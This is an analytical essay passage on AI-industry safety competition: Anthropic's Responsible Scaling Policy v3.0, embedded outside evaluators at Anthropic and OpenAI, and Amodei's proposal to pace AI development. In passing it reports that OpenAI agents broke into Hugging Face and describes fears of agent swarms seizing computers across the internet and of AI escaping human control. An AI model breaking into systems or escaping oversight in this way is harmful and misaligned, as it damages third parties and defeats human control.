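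Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, thinks the race to the top can improve safety but can't be relied on. In *Don't rely on a race to the top* (April 2025), he accepts that competition makes companies fix some problems. Customers complain when a chatbot is untrustworthy, and once one company has a solution, its competitors are under pressure to find one. But he objects that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that nobody acts unsafely. He uses the term "adoption problem" for the difficulty of getting every relevant developer to adopt good enough practices, and his example is the 17 months between Anthropic's framework and Meta's. He wants minimum standards that apply to everyone, which he calls "lifting up the floor".

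Suppose five developers each have a 4 percent chance of causing a disaster, independently of one another. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 18 percent. If four of them follow a good example and each cut their risk to 1 percent, the total falls to about 8 percent, but about half of the remaining risk comes from the one developer that ignored the example. If that developer also gains customers by being faster, the other four will find it harder to stay careful.

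Customers notice when a chatbot flatters them, but they can't see whether a foreign government could steal the model, and most of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. Competition for customers should therefore do least to reduce the worst risks, which safety-minded companies were founded to prevent. Adler grants that Anthropic, as far as he knows, has never claimed that a race to the top would be enough.

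### When the promise became expensive

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the first version stated that the company's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. Version 3.0 dropped that language. The table lists the main changes, based on Williams and Freund's comparison.

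| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic will pause if it can't put adequate safeguards in place | No such commitment |
| Stronger safeguards in future | Anthropic will adopt them, but may relax them if a competitor passes the same threshold without equivalent ones | Anthropic will adopt them if other companies do or if it has a clear lead |
| Protecting models from theft by foreign states | A commitment at higher capability levels | A recommendation to the whole industry, which Anthropic will "strive to advance" |
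| Public reporting | Reports on particular models | Regular reports on overall risk, and a list of safety goals that are not binding |

Anthropic argued that if it stopped to build safeguards and others didn't, less careful developers might take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said that no single company could provide some of the strongest protections. RAND had judged that its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security services. Anthropic had expected its thresholds to persuade other companies and governments that a danger had arrived, but it said it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one, and the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth.

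According to Williams and Freund, the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to decide that a model hadn't reached a dangerous level, because declaring that it had would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause.

The earlier commitment was weaker than it sounded. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for catastrophe. The second version extended this exception to cases where any competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had still given the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A reader commented on the LessWrong copy that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the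 policy did bind the company.

This is the clearest evidence against the race to the top. Anthropic had hoped to pull its rivals up to its own standard. When that standard became hard to maintain, it decided it couldn't stay far above them. Its stated policy is now to accept more risk because a rival might otherwise get ahead, which is racing by the definition used here.

In Anthropic's defence, it kept every safeguard it already had, and a clarification in April confirmed that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should (Anthropic, 2026). Williams and Freund, who disliked the change at first, came to prefer an honest statement of the company's intentions over a promise it probably wouldn't have kept. The new policy also commits Anthropic to a serious effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguard if the cost is comparable. That clause makes the race to the top a written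 commitment, but it leaves out safeguards that would cost much more, which are the ones that test whether companies will follow a good example.

Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. If that happens, Anthropic will have shown that a company can lead its rivals to lower their safety standards as well as raise them.

### Outsiders inside the companies

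The pledges on embedded evaluators are a newer test, and in some respects a better one, because the companies' arrangements with the same evaluator can be compared. On 15 October, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* described Anthropic's terms. Six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data or the models' design. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological risks, needs permission to publish.

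OpenAI followed on 16 November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the material the assessors may need, including unfinished models, source code and training data. Access to people is narrower. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal messages, and asked readers to imagine being an "employee" on those terms. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it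 expects to deepen the relationships.

OpenAI matched the promise within a day and delivered part of it two months later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but found that it fell short of Altman's pledge. He also noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling September's White House accord and didn't mention the pledge.

OpenAI had several reasons to act besides Anthropic's example. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and California sued it in November over that incident and others. The lawsuit can't have started the programme, because Reuters reported in October that OpenAI was already negotiating with evaluators over what they could publish. The July attack probably did make Altman readier to agree, but he didn't offer employee-level access until two months later, on the same day as Anthropic. The accord may itself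 reflect Anthropic's influence, since Amodei writes that it recommended similar steps to the whole industry.

We don't yet know what OpenAI will do when an evaluator finds something embarrassing. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, dated 13 November, described a six-week pilot, which couldn't end before late December. Anthropic has already had some experience of this. In November METR published a report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research, and NPR says the report led to concern in the field and calls for new regulation.

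### Asking everyone to slow down

By the summer of 2026, some people inside the companies had stopped expecting a good example to be enough to influence rivals. Employees who signed the July letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked the government to help control the speed of automated AI research, which no company could do alone. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI sincerely thought it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

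Amodei's essay borrowed the letter's phrase and linked to it, but went further, calling for slower progress immediately. His first reason was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was a fear that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over computers across the whole internet. He thought proposals to pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much, but he argued that an extra year or two now would greatly reduce the danger.

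His plan had three steps: embedded evaluators, then an agreement among companies in democracies to limit the pace of development, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He stressed that pacing development did not mean halting it.

In Amodei's view, democracies could slow AI development only by as much as they were ahead of China. He agreed with Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and wrote that projects linked to the Communist Party would run the same risks that American companies were trying to avoid. Even if those projects kept control of their AI, he thought, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backed chip controls, stronger protection against the theft of models and measures against unauthorised distillation.

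*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), published the day after the essay, attacks this part of it. Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about education and AI, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserted the danger of a Chinese lead without showing how it would arise. Like Kahl, he points out that a country can lead in one kind of AI and not in others. He adds that a better model isn't enough to build an air force, because drones also require minerals, factories, engineers and supply chains. He would ask what any supposed lead lets one side do to the other, whether the other side has a defence, and whether the next release will cancel the lead.

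These are fair questions, and Amodei's limit depends on the answers. Somebody has to measure the lead, and they could find a lead of several months or none, depending on what they measure.

Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control but treating AI in Chinese hands as an obedient weapon. This is less convincing, because the passage Bauschard quotes considers first what happens if the Chinese projects lose control and then what happens if they don't. A better version of the objection is that if losing control is likely, a lead gives America little protection, so Amodei should be willing to trade more of it for a deal. Like Katzke and Futerman, Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead might provoke China to act before it's too late.

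### Who refused, and why

The heads of the rival companies mostly agreed with Amodei, at least in public. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Musk and Hassabis also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg was the exception. On 15 September he implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat. He presented caution as something to be proud of, as a race to the top is supposed to encourage, but declined the coordination that Amodei now thought necessary.

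*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump rejected a slowdown in AI development outright, saying America was ahead of China and had to stay there. Leavy (2026) sided with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

Critics say that politicians refused safety advocates with an argument the advocates had helped to spread. Trump and Speaker Johnson did cite China in refusing them, and Amodei had helped to spread the argument by urging democracies to stay ahead in AI since 2024. He did so again in his September essay, so an opponent only had to say that America's lead was too small to give any of it up.

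It is much less clear that Trump refused because safety advocates had spread the argument. Zuckerberg and industry lobbyists had used it against regulation before Anthropic existed, and the investors and defence suppliers with the most influence on Trump's AI policy had their own reasons to repeat it. Trump would very probably have talked about beating China even if Amodei had never mentioned it.

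He may also have had other motives. In *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, Chris Hyams (2026) calls the China argument a "self-serving con". Hyams is a former chief executive of the jobs website Indeed and sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI rules. He argues that the loudest opponents of a slowdown have a financial stake in AI's growth, and that a government truly afraid of China wouldn't have let Nvidia sell chips there again. He also expects Chinese companies, which own about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, to slow down if American ones do.

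If Hyams is right, the critics' charge is weaker, because an official who only wants an excuse will find one anyway. But the official still has to convince Congress and voters, and a warning about China is more believable from someone who also wants AI to slow down. Safety advocates probably did the most harm by making the argument respectable to people who would have discounted it from an investor. Showing this would take evidence that members of Congress or officials relied on Amodei's warnings when they rejected his proposal.

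Some people distrusted Anthropic as well as its advice. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He accepted that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubted that the industry should police itself. Anthropic's success at the frontier makes its advice less persuasive to readers who agree with Karpf, whereas the case for competing assumed that success would make others listen.

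Trump rejected what would have slowed AI development, but within three weeks of the essay he had agreed to an incident channel with China and signed the accord, which calls for outside assessment of the companies' controls.

In November Amodei asked for laws and proposed five principles: assessment of risks, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own development completely, and pacing. The proposal is close to Adler's floor. Amodei still rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He was giving people who want AI development to stop much the same answer Trump had given him. By December the Democrats were planning binding rules, but no law yet limited the pace of development.

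### The world without these companies

Amodei believes that Anthropic's record justifies its strategy, and that the company's existence can make AI less dangerous than it would otherwise be. The record can't establish this, because it doesn't show what would have happened if Anthropic had never been founded. Another company might have published the first safety framework, or the British government might have obtained one by asking. METR might have written one, since it doesn't have to build frontier models to know how to test them. The industry might equally have done nothing until the first serious accident.

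Influence on rivals' safety practices is also easier to document than acceleration. Safety frameworks have authors and dates, so people can trace who copied whom, but there is no comparable record of how many months earlier rivals released models because of an additional competitor. Amodei acknowledges that the race to the top works better for the company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. Even if every example is accurate, the examples show only that Anthropic went more slowly than it could have. The field might still have gone faster than it would have without Anthropic.

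Internal OpenAI documents from the autumn of 2023 could show whether its managers were thinking of Anthropic or of the British government when they wrote their framework. Researchers could also compare companies that hire from the same pool as Anthropic with companies that don't. Chinese developers mostly don't, and they rarely published safety reports until the accidents of 2026. This is consistent with the race to the top working mainly through recruitment, but Chinese developers also face different laws, customers and investors.
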